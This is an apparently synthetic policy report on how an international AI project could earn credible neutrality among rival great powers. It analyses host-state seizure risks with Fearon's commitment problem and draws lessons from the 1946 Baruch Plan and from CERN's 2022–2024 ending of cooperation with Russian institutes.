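# How an International AI Project Could Be Seen as Neutral by Rival Great Powers

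## What a rival must believe before it accepts a project as neutral

An international AI project is an organisation through which governments jointly fund, oversee or develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The usual model is CERN, the laboratory near Geneva where European states together built particle accelerators that few could have afforded alone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two such bodies. The Frontier AI Collaborative would develop leading AI systems and distribute them, including to countries that cannot build their own. The paper compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel on which states can draw. The AI Safety Project would bring researchers together, as CERN does, and give them computing power and advanced models to study AI's risks. Other proposals borrow from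 the satellite consortium Intelsat, and China and the United States each promote their own initiatives.

Any such project has to deal with the great powers, the states strong enough to threaten or obstruct it alone. These are chiefly the United States, China and Russia (before 1991, the Soviet Union). Whether a great power is outside the project or is a member that distrusts the others, it will ask whether the project is really a tool of its rival. It will look hardest at the host state, where the project's offices, staff or machines are located.

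### What a host could take

Developers train a modern AI model by running an algorithm on specialised chips. The algorithm processes enormous quantities of data and gradually adjusts a long list of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does its tasks well. In AI, "compute" means the chips and the data centres that house them.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is much easier to control than model weights. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect the site, and its owner can physically keep people out. A few firms dominate several steps of chip production, which gives governments a way to cut off a buyer. Weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original and takes nothing from the owner. Anyone with a copy and enough compute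 can run the model or train it further to change what it does.

A host could take the project by sending police into the data centre, which everyone would know about the same day, or by having one of its agencies copy the weights, which the other members might never discover.

### Why a rival would care

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe the most extreme form of the fear. A state that alone had AI able to outperform people at most cognitive tasks might gain new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and great skill at interfering in other countries' politics. Some writers go further and foresee a "decisive strategic advantage", with which one state could get its way on every front indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that this is possible, since the leading state would have to make nuclear retaliation bearable. But they argue that a government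 that believes it will lose its sovereignty might risk nuclear war to prevent that, even if it is wrong.

A rival that did not accept the project as neutral might go to war over it, but could also act against it in many ways short of war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and judges the probability of war low in absolute terms, though higher for a war to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than for a war to prevent one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) discusses a scheme that its proponents call "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which states respond to any rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.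 A rival would probably have time for this. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that China would likely notice and be able to respond if the decisive advances took months or years. A rival could also withhold chips from an international project, press its smaller members to leave, or rush ahead with a programme of its own.

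A project is neutral if it does not in fact serve one power against another. Perceived neutrality is a rival's belief that this is so, whether or not the belief is right. After AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, surpassed the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest cite. DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company, and no government ran it. A project with governments on its board can expect even less trust. Credible neutrality is perceived neutrality that rests on limits the rival can check for itself, and a rival that distrusts every promise will accept only this kind.

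### The commitment problem

Suspicion of a rival's promises can be rational. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account. Because war is costly, two states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, but rational leaders sometimes fail to do so for two reasons. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a bargain to war, but at least one would gain by breaking it later and no authority above them can enforce it.

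Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to attack. Repeated interaction, the usual remedy for cheating in game theory, does not help here because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

States can also go to war without malice. In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states understand each other's motives perfectly and both would like to avoid fighting, but one is growing stronger. It would gladly promise not to demand more once it has grown, but the promise is worthless because it will then have both the leverage and the incentive to break it. The declining state attacks now because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. A similar problem arises when states negotiate over something that is itself a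 source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, in large part because the Finns believed that Stalin would use the advantage to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell (2006) traced all these cases to a single mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. Rightly or wrongly, people expect advanced AI to cause such a shift.

Fearon also argued that a rising state can have good reason to limit or hand over the sources of its new strength, since doing so may avert an attack. Great powers in classical European diplomacy did something similar when they let their neighbours make compensating gains. Giving a rival some real control over a project's machines would follow the same logic.

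### When a host would seize

Seizure means that the host state takes control of the project's property, data or machines, by force or by legal order. A rough condition for it is easy to write down. The host seizes if

(chance of success × value of sole control) − penalties > value of the continuing joint project.

Here the host faces the penalties whether or not its attempt to seize the project succeeds, and a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. In an invented example, sole control is worth 100 to the host, the penalties come to 20, and its part in the joint project is worth 50. If the host has a 0.9 chance of success, seizure is worth 90 − 20 = 70, so it seizes the project. If the chance is 0.5, seizure is worth only 50 − 20 = 30, so it leaves the project alone. The break-even chance is 0.7. Fearon's condition for a state not to attack has the same form: its share of the peaceful bargain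 must exceed its chance of winning if it attacks, minus its losses from fighting.

The rival, however, acts on its own estimates. Suppose the host privately puts its chance of a successful seizure at 0.5 and would never try, while the rival's analysts put it at 0.9. The rival will wrongly treat the project as a front, and the host will have no easy way to correct it, because a host that was planning a seizure would offer the same assurances. Fearon notes that before the war of 1904, the Japanese and Russian estimates of their own chances of victory added up to more than 1. Japan could not resolve the disagreement by announcing how good its forces were, because the Russians had no reason to believe it.

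The temptation to seize the project can grow over time. If better models raise the value of sole control to 200 and nothing else changes, seizure is worth 80 even with a 0.5 chance of success, and only penalties above 50 would deter the host. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem: sums that look enormous today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the government that signs the treaty may not be the one that faces the temptation. They put little faith in the penalties for breaking a public promise, because voters may not punish a leader who cheats a foreign adversary for their benefit, and other states can punish a cheat only if it still needs to deal with them. But the value of the joint project may also rise. If the members share the better models and the host's part becomes worth 100, seizure at 80 is no longer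 tempting.

Patell and Guest distinguish costly signals, which work by imposing or risking some cost, from "foreclosure guarantees", actions after which a state would find it difficult or impossible to threaten its adversaries' survival. For the host of an AI project, a foreclosure guarantee is anything that lowers the chance of success, though not necessarily to zero. In the example, the rival only has to believe that the chance is below 0.7. Patell and Guest also point out that an adversary unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible needs less reassurance than one that is certain, and may need it only until it catches up.

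When two great powers belong to the same project, each may worry that the other will try to seize it first. In Fearon's model, no division of the benefits can hold if moving first, rather than second, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Suppose one side's chance of winning is 0.9 if it moves first and 0.3 if the other does, and fighting would cost each side 0.2 of what is at stake. The difference in chances is 0.6 and the combined costs are 0.4. One power would want at least 0.7 of the benefits to refrain from attacking and the other at least 0.5, which is more than there is to share. Fearon thought such an extreme case unlikely. He thought that the advantage of striking first more often narrows the range of workable bargains and so aggravates other disputes.

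### What a formal organisation adds

States have no world government to enforce their agreements, but international organisations can partly substitute for one. In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) identify two key properties that explain why governments set up such bodies: centralisation and independence. A centralised organisation does the common work with its own staff and procedures. An independent one can act with some freedom from any single member, so states can entrust it with tasks they would never leave to each other, such as keeping a common asset or establishing the facts in a dispute. Abbott and Snidal add that these organisations help states enforce international commitments. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) argue that the familiar package of features these organisations offer remains surprisingly appealing.

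In the inequality, independence can lower the host's chance of success, because a staff that does not answer to the host is harder to take over quietly. It can also raise the penalties, because the host would be breaking a treaty with every member at once. But an international organisation has no army, and the nearest police are under the host's control.

Whether governments believe in this independence is a separate question, on which there is some survey evidence. *Birds of a feather* (Heinzel, Richter and colleagues, 2020) studied perceptions of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Under the Bank's founding articles, its staff "owe their duty entirely to the Bank and to no other authority", and the IMF's articles are almost identical. Yet both have their headquarters in Washington, close to the US government. Americans and Europeans settle who leads them through an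 informal deal, and the United States has the largest share of votes in both.

In 2016 the team wrote to 454 senior civil servants in 121 countries, each chiefly responsible for monetary policy, banking regulation, tax or debt management. Of these, 169 replied (38%), and since each could rate both institutions, there were 290 usable ratings. The officials marked on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the secretariat's work in their field was biased towards the interests of specific countries. About 43% of the ratings count as a verdict of impartiality. Some 35% of officials judged the World Bank biased and 30% the IMF, and the rest took the middle position. (The article's account of the coding runs backwards, with agreement that an institution is biased counted as a vote for its impartiality; the published shares fit together only if the scale ran the other way.)

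Officials were more likely to judge an institution impartial when they shared its economic thinking. Each extra point of agreement between an institution's advice and the official's national policy outlook raised the odds of this judgement by 42%, and each step towards freer markets on a five-step index raised them by 80%. Whether a country had few votes for the size of its economy, few staff for its population, or poor relations with Washington had no consistent effect. The agreement measure could reflect existing trust, because officials who already trust the IMF may also say that its advice fits, but the market index comes from outside the survey and supports the same conclusion.

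The survey does not show that votes and staffing are unimportant. All the respondents were judging the same two institutions, so it compares countries' places within one design and cannot show how a different design would have changed their views. The other finding is more awkward for an AI project. Officials who share an organisation's outlook seem willing to overlook where it is based, but a rival great power probably will not share the project's outlook and must find reassurance in things it can inspect.

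### Five questions a rival would ask

A rival will ask whether the host could seize the project and who would notice. Most international organisations rely on a headquarters agreement, a treaty with the host state that fixes immunities and rights of access. Such a treaty adds to the penalties for seizure, but it does little to reduce the chance that a seizure would succeed unless there are also physical or technical safeguards.

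The location of the project's compute also matters, because a single site gives its host the best chance of seizing all of it. If the members spread the machines over several territories, no host can take everything, though each can switch off its own part. Large data centres are hard to hide, so a rival has some chance of checking their location without the project's help.

A rival will want to know who works at the project and who else pays them. Governments often lend staff to international bodies, an arrangement known as secondment, and usually keep paying their salaries. If the work also requires a security clearance, which is a national government's permission to handle its secrets, that government effectively chooses the staff. A rival will suspect the other side's seconded experts of spying, and will want its own experts inside for much the same purpose.

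In the project's normal operation, voting rules determine what a rival could block. If a decision needs two thirds of the votes, members with just over one third hold a blocking minority. A distrustful power will want one to protect itself against hostile uses of the model, but its partners will fear that it means to paralyse the project.

Last, a rival must be satisfied with who can copy the weights and who can count on the outputs, meaning use of the models, the research results and any revenue. The members could keep the weights encrypted under a threshold scheme, which splits the key into shares so that a set number of holders must act together to use it. They would still have to decide what each member receives. A member that can only query a model on another state's machines can lose access within hours. Giving a member its own copy and compute would prevent this, but nobody could then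 take the copy back.

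## The Baruch Plan of 1946: atomic plants on many territories and the dispute over the veto

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed handing the dangerous parts of atomic technology to an international body. The proposal failed within a year. Like anyone designing an international AI project, its drafters needed rival states to trust machines on one another's territory.

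In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare a position for it. The committee passed the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power corporation. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, the best known of the four, and three company executives. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

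### Plants that nobody could defend

The consultants first rejected the simplest scheme, under which states would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check on them. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so an inspector would have to work out what its owners intended. Barnard and colleagues argued that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to tell whether someone is misusing a lawful one.

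The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and own all reactors and separation plants that could yield material for bombs. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if a new material proved dangerous. Anyone else who mined uranium, for any purpose, would be breaking the rules.

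Nations and firms would keep the safer work, such as small research reactors, under licence. The Authority's scientists would visit the licensed laboratories as advisers, and the consultants expected them to learn more than formal inspectors could. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might ask the site's government to grant access.

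The plants would still have to stand on some nation's territory. The consultants thought a United Nations guard might be desirable, but it could be "little more than a token" against the host's own forces. They relied mainly on geography instead, proposing that the Authority's charter include a plan for locating plants and stockpiles to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have similar plants on theirs and need not be at a disadvantage. As lesser precautions, the Authority would choose plant designs that made misuse harder and keep its stockpiles small.

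The consultants applied this reasoning to their own country. All the American plants were in the United States, so other nations could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret bomb programmes of their own. Those nations would feel safer only when the Authority had built similar plants inside their borders.

In terms of the earlier inequality, this design leaves a host's chance of success close to 1 but lowers the value of what it would gain. In the invented example, sole control is worth 100, penalties are 20 and a part in the joint project is worth 50. A seizure certain to succeed is therefore worth 80, so the host goes ahead. But a host that seizes one set of plants among several does not get sole control. If its gain is worth only 60, seizure yields 40 and the host is better off staying in the project.

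The design also relied on the seizure of a plant giving warning well before any bomb was made. The consultants called such a seizure a "clear signal of warlike intent". Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan at the United Nations, estimated in the speech printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb. One that seized a working plant might need 12 months, or a good deal less if it had prepared in secret. He added that presumably nobody would start a war with only one bomb.

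In the consultants' chapter on the transition, in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the United States uses those months to take over the available facilities and prepare for atomic war. States would thus answer one seizure with more seizures. This response protects states with plants to seize, but a member with none on its soil would have to rely on a neighbour. Spreading the plants would also spread the means of making bombs, since on Baruch's figures a country several years from a bomb would be about a year away once the Authority had built there.

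The consultants hoped to "denature" uranium and plutonium by mixing in another isotope, making them unsuitable for bombs but still usable in reactors. They admitted that a state with enough skill and effort might reverse the process. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, reports that other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project. No one has made denaturing work since, and without it, the line between safe work for nations and dangerous work for the Authority was much harder to draw.

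### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Baruch, a financier, as American representative on the Commission largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, but his speech of 14 June kept much of their structure. The Authority would own or manage all the activities that endangered world security and distribute them throughout the world. Zaidi and Dafoe think that he shifted mining and refining towards private industry, though he told the Commission that the pattern of control would depend on geological and economic facts.

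Baruch's main addition was punishment. The consultants had relied on early warning and the balance of plants, and an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory describes their approach to enforcement as transparency and cooperation. Baruch wanted a list of offences, including seizure of the Authority's plants, with penalties as immediate and certain as possible. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five great powers agreed, so each of them could veto its own punishment. In Atomic Archive's text of the speech, Baruch insists that "there must be no veto" for states that broke their promises on atomic weapons. He confined the demand to atomic matters and justified it by the need for speed, since an atomic attack could come before a debate was over. The consultants had made no such demand and had even suggested the Security Council as a possible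 overseer of the Authority.

Several well-placed Americans, including Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, thought the quarrel over the veto pointless. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories could take whatever action they liked, including war, and no vote in the Council would stop them. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suspect that Baruch made so much of the veto in public that he left himself little room to compromise.

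The argument is sound for punishment, but the Authority would also have had to decide where to build plants, whom to license and which regions to survey. A power that expected to lose those votes had reason to want a veto even if it never planned to cheat.

### The problem of who disarms first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a much simpler scheme, which Zaidi and Dafoe summarise. States would agree never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Violations would count as crimes against humanity, but each state would set the penalties in its own law. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would see that states kept the agreement. Both would answer to the Security Council, where the permanent members would keep their veto.

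The American order was the reverse. In the letter accompanying the consultants' report, Acheson's committee described a transfer in stages, starting with raw materials, then industrial production, and finally explosives. It noted that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs when talks began, or even when the Authority opened. Baruch likewise said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after a control system was working effectively and punishments were in place.

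Either order of steps leaves one side exposed. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would admit surveyors to its uranium deposits while the United States still had its bombs and factories. Washington could then abandon the process and keep the survey results, which Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a hidden American veto. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium, and the United States asked to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

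Zaidi and Dafoe count the early survey among Baruch's changes, but the consultants had already called control of raw materials the Authority's "first job". The consultants also wrote, in the chapter that Atomic Archive reproduces, that if the effort collapsed at any point during the transition, the United States would be in a favourable position on atomic weapons. They meant this to reassure Americans, but the report was public and Moscow could read it too.

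Under the sequence Gromyko proposed, the United States would have had to give up its bombs within three months and then rely on Soviet law to punish Soviet violators. This is a clear case of Fearon's commitment problem, because whichever government gave something up first would have had no way to make the other do its part.

Secrecy confused the bargaining further. Zaidi and Dafoe mention an American war plan of January 1946 that assumed the country had 196 bombs when it had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the true figure in 1947. Few of the officials who feared for the American lead knew that, with so few bombs, it lay mostly in plants and trained people. Gromyko's proposal focused on weapons and would largely have left those alone.

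Overlapping steps might have reduced the risk to each side. The State Department plan that Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945 allowed work on one stage to start before the previous one was complete. But Byrnes left out key passages on stages when he presented it. This upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back.

### Majorities and foreigners on Soviet soil

*Pravda*'s first detailed attack on the plan focused on its stages, and asked why the Americans could keep making bombs through most of the process. The other Soviet objections would have applied even with a fairer timetable.

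One Soviet objection was that the Soviet Union would always be outnumbered. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought that any controlling organisation would probably be American in practice. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, gives the same reason for the rejection of 24 July: the new body would decide by majority vote, outside the control of the Security Council, and the United States had the majority.

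At the end of December, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union abstained on the ground that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The report could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The following March, the Council only asked for a second report.

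With twelve equal votes, a two-thirds rule lets five members block a decision and a three-quarters rule lets four. Moscow could count on two. Only a rule requiring eleven votes would have given it a blocking minority, and at that point it might as well ask for a veto, as it did. (Later organisations tried weighted votes.)

The Soviet Union also objected to foreign access because surveyors and plant managers would learn the locations of its uranium and atomic sites, which would help anyone who wanted to bomb them. The fear had some basis, as Zaidi and Dafoe name three American generals, Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, among those who favoured force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Stalin also opposed foreign missions in general, and openness might have weakened his regime at home. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans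 enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to the Soviet Union's existence. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspection thorough enough to expose cheating often also exposes the inspected state to attack.

Foreign ownership was an even larger demand. The Authority would have owned mines, refineries and reactors inside the Soviet planned economy, and the reactors would have produced a great deal of power. The consultants had asked what an international agency could do with so much power inside a national economy, but had offered no detailed answer.

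### Whether Stalin would have accepted any design

Perhaps Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the plan's details. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan.

David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, uses cables from Stalin's papers to show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely and adjusted their position. In October 1946 Skobeltsyn warned Molotov that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. Stalin soon told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 9 November he approved Molotov's proposal for permanent control with special inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway does not take this as proof that they thought an agreement possible or even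 desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, and to do so he needed a coherent alternative to the American plan.

Some forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. If that was part of why Stalin would have refused, he was responding to the commitment problem and might have acted differently towards a rival whose compliance he could verify. But Gromyko's recollection cannot show what Stalin would have done with a better offer.

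Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Support was weak in Washington too. By mid-1946, they find, Truman's administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. They doubt that clearer or better informed policymaking would have changed the outcome, and warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side than about the American side.

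Other historians are more open to the possibility of a different outcome. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. Shane Maddock reads the Baruch Plan as a deliberate and obvious propaganda ploy. If he is right, the Soviet refusal is poor evidence of how Moscow would have treated a sincere offer.

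The Soviet bomb programme is weaker evidence than it seems that Moscow did not want a treaty. The United States also kept making bombs during the talks, and a government that half hoped for a treaty would still have wanted a bomb in case the talks failed. Stalin's hostility to foreign missions is stronger evidence, because the American plan needed foreigners on Soviet soil from the start. That hostility also made 1946 a poor test of the rule for siting plants. Zaidi and Dafoe list no Soviet objection to the balance of plants. When the United Nations later considered quotas for atomic production, a Soviet directive of November 1948 treated them as useless without a prohibition of the bomb.

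### What carries over to AI

The consultants' view that guards could not hold a plant against its host largely applies to data centres too. So does their idea of forbidding an operation whatever its motive. If only the project could lawfully train models above a certain size, any such training elsewhere would be a violation. But uranium mining in 1946 had few other uses, while large data centres have many. Zaidi and Dafoe add that states controlled early atomic technology, whereas private companies do most AI development and will probably continue whatever governments do.

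An AI project might remove a model's dangerous abilities before giving members a copy, as the Authority was to denature its nuclear fuel, making it unsuitable for bombs, before leasing it out. But a member with enough compute could try to train the abilities back in.

The siting rule works for compute but fails for weights. Chips are like reactors in that each one is in only one country at a time. A state that seized an atomic plant would get only the material in that plant, but a state that seized a data centre holding a complete copy of the weights would get the whole model. The other members would still have their copies, so some balance would survive, but each state would then have unrestricted use of the model, which the project may well have been meant to prevent.

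Seizing a data centre would also give less warning than seizing an atomic plant. Baruch expected up to a year between the seizure of a plant and a bomb, but a host that took over a data centre with the model already running on it could use the model the same day. Unlike removing plutonium from a plant, copying a model's weights leaves no shortfall that an auditor can find.

A head start could also matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state is sure it could retaliate after an attack, and that AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. A state that got its first bombs some months after its rival could still hope to deter it later. If a few months' lead in AI allowed the leader to pull further ahead, a rival would be less reassured by having similar machines on its own territory.

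The order of disarmament is harder to settle for AI. The United States could have dismantled its bombs in front of witnesses, and inspectors could have compared the remaining material with the records of the plants that made it, but no state can prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Even if a leading power accepted something like Gromyko's three-month deadline, its rival would have little reason to believe that the weights were gone, so the leading power would have to give up chips to make a concession its rival could see.

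Some differences from 1946 favour an agreement on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe think the great powers of 1946 had much more zero-sum relations than today's and knew less about each other. They also suggest that a symmetrical bargain would have been easier to find if the powers had been equal in nuclear and conventional strength. Where two powers have AI models of similar quality, neither has a monopoly to surrender, and they could make concessions in equal steps.

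An AI project could also avoid the worst of the problem by not claiming a monopoly. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that looks for lessons about superintelligent AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement, such as that of the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency of 1957, may be much more feasible than a single powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology. Galilei is unsure which lessons matter most. A joint laboratory that left national programmes alone would not require any country to disarm, so none would have to go first. But a rival would then also have to worry about the host's national programme and what might pass to it from the laboratory.

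## CERN and ITER: what happened to Russia's place in two science projects

CERN, a joint laboratory in Europe since the 1950s, has never asked a government to give up a weapon or a research programme, and Soviet and later Russian physicists worked with it for most of its history. ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in the south of France, has the United States, China and Russia as full members. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes, while Russia kept its seat at ITER and continued its work there. Both projects do civilian physics. France hosts ITER and part of CERN, so geography does not explain the difference.

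### Geneva and the CERN Convention

Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints, among the founding documents, a message the physicist Louis de Broglie sent to a European cultural conference in Lausanne in 1949 and a resolution UNESCO passed at Florence in 1950. In February 1952 a group of governments signed an agreement to plan the laboratory, and that October their provisional council chose Geneva over sites in Denmark, the Netherlands and France. Switzerland was near the middle of western Europe, had stayed neutral in the war and already housed several international organisations.

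Some Genevans feared that an atomic laboratory would compromise Swiss neutrality and endanger the city, and they forced a cantonal referendum in June 1953. The laboratory's supporters won by more than two to one.

Overheid.nl, a Dutch government site, lists twelve states at CERN's founding conference, all of them European. They included Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Stalin, but neither the Soviet Union nor any of its allies. Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which they agreed, states that the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available in some other way. But no member has to hand over anything that it thinks would harm its own security. Britain, which had tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, could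 therefore join without opening its weapons work to anyone.

Each CERN member state has one vote, although each pays roughly in proportion to its national income. Most decisions need a simple majority, the budget needs two thirds of the members voting, and admitting a new member needs unanimity. The London think tank Chatham House, in an essay on whether AI needs its own CERN, argues that this system stops any single member from abusing its position. That may be true, but the system has never been tested with a great power as a member. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union joined, so neither had to accept a vote equal to Norway's.

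CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government, and the members promise not to try to influence them. CERN is also immune from legal process in both host countries, under a Swiss agreement of 1955 and a later French one. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) describes lawsuits to stop the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest machine, brought by people who feared it would create a black hole that might swallow the Earth. Jurisdictional hurdles kept every suit from reaching a ruling on the merits.

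Immunity protects against lawsuits and court orders only as long as the host government honours it. CERN's founders could accept this because a host had little to gain by breaking it. If Switzerland sent police into the tunnels, it would seize only part of a ring that now also runs under France. It could not run the experiments without the thousands of visiting scientists, and everyone can already read the results.

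The CERN Convention made little provision for a host country that turned hostile. The original text, printed in FCDO (1960), the British foreign ministry's treaty series, placed CERN's seat at Geneva. Since 1971 two thirds of the members have been able to move the seat, but only to a place where CERN has another laboratory, and the 27-kilometre tunnel would have to stay where it is.

### Dubna and the Cold War exchanges

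In March 1956 the Soviet Union and its allies founded their own laboratory, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, at Dubna, about 130 km north of Moscow. It soon formed a close partnership with CERN, and the two exchanged staff and equipment throughout the Cold War, according to CERN Courier's *CERN-JINR reciprocal observers* (2015). CERN formalized its ties with Soviet institutes in 1967. Its engineers built equipment for a new Soviet accelerator at Serpukhov, then the most powerful in the world, and in return its physicists could do experiments there.

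The Soviet Union therefore never had to accept CERN as neutral ground. Each bloc had a laboratory on its own territory and could send people to the other's machines. If either side had stopped the exchanges, the other would have lost some visits and borrowed equipment but kept its own laboratory. The American consultants of 1946 had hoped for a similar balance when they proposed spreading atomic plants among nations, but their plan required foreign ownership inside the Soviet Union, while the laboratory exchanges did not.

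After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia drew closer to CERN. It signed a cooperation agreement in 1993 and a new one in 2019, and held observer status at the CERN Council, the body of member states that governs the laboratory. Russian factories melted down more than a million brass shell casings from a Soviet navy stockpile and machined the metal into parts for one of the detectors at CERN's collider. Although Russia did a great deal of work at CERN, it never became a member and had no vote there.

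### How CERN ended the cooperation

On 8 March 2022, within two weeks of the invasion, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. On 25 March it endorsed the management's suspension of all exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia and Belarus, and stopped new scientists from their institutes from joining. CERN Council's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) records these steps and justifies them on the grounds that aggression by one country against another runs against the organisation's values.

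CERN's cooperation agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives at least six months' notice. In June 2022 the CERN Council declared that it intended to let the Russian and Belarusian agreements expire in 2024, and it confirmed the decision in December 2023. The Belarusian agreement was to end on 27 June 2024 and the Russian one on 30 November (CERN, 2023). CERN therefore broke no treaty and gave both countries more than two years' warning.

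About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes, several hundred of them from Dubna, worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Estimates of how many lost their place in November 2024 differ. Kyiv Independent's *CERN ends cooperation with Russian institutes* (2024) gives some 350, Swissinfo gives over 400, and a CERN spokesman said "less than 500" in Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*.

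CERN went by a scientist's employer, not nationality, so a Russian with a post at a German university could stay. In the two and a half years before the deadline, colleagues helped some affected scientists find such posts. They gave priority to people for whom returning to Russia would be dangerous, some of whom had signed statements against the government, and to people who would be hard to replace on the accelerator or the experiments. About 90 found new employers in Europe or the United States. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

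The remaining partners had to cover Russia's planned contributions, which were 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and about 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades, spread over several years. Joachim Mnich, then CERN's research director, told *Physics Today* that he thought the laboratory had managed in most cases to pass on the departing scientists' knowledge, though there might be exceptions "where science will suffer".

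The Russian foreign ministry called the decision politicised and absolutely unacceptable. RIA Novosti's *В РАН рассказали о программе трудоустройства физиков, вернувшихся из ЦЕРН* (2026) reports this reaction and a Russian programme, due to start in 2026, to find work for physicists who come home. Gennady Krasnikov, president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, expects the returning physicists to help with large machines in Russia.

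The Council treated the institute in Dubna differently, deciding in June 2024 not to end CERN's separate agreement with it. Under limits set in March 2022, existing joint work can continue, but the two cannot start new projects, and only scientists who already worked with CERN can take part. The agreement renewed under its own terms for five years in January 2025, so CERN can next let it lapse in January 2030.

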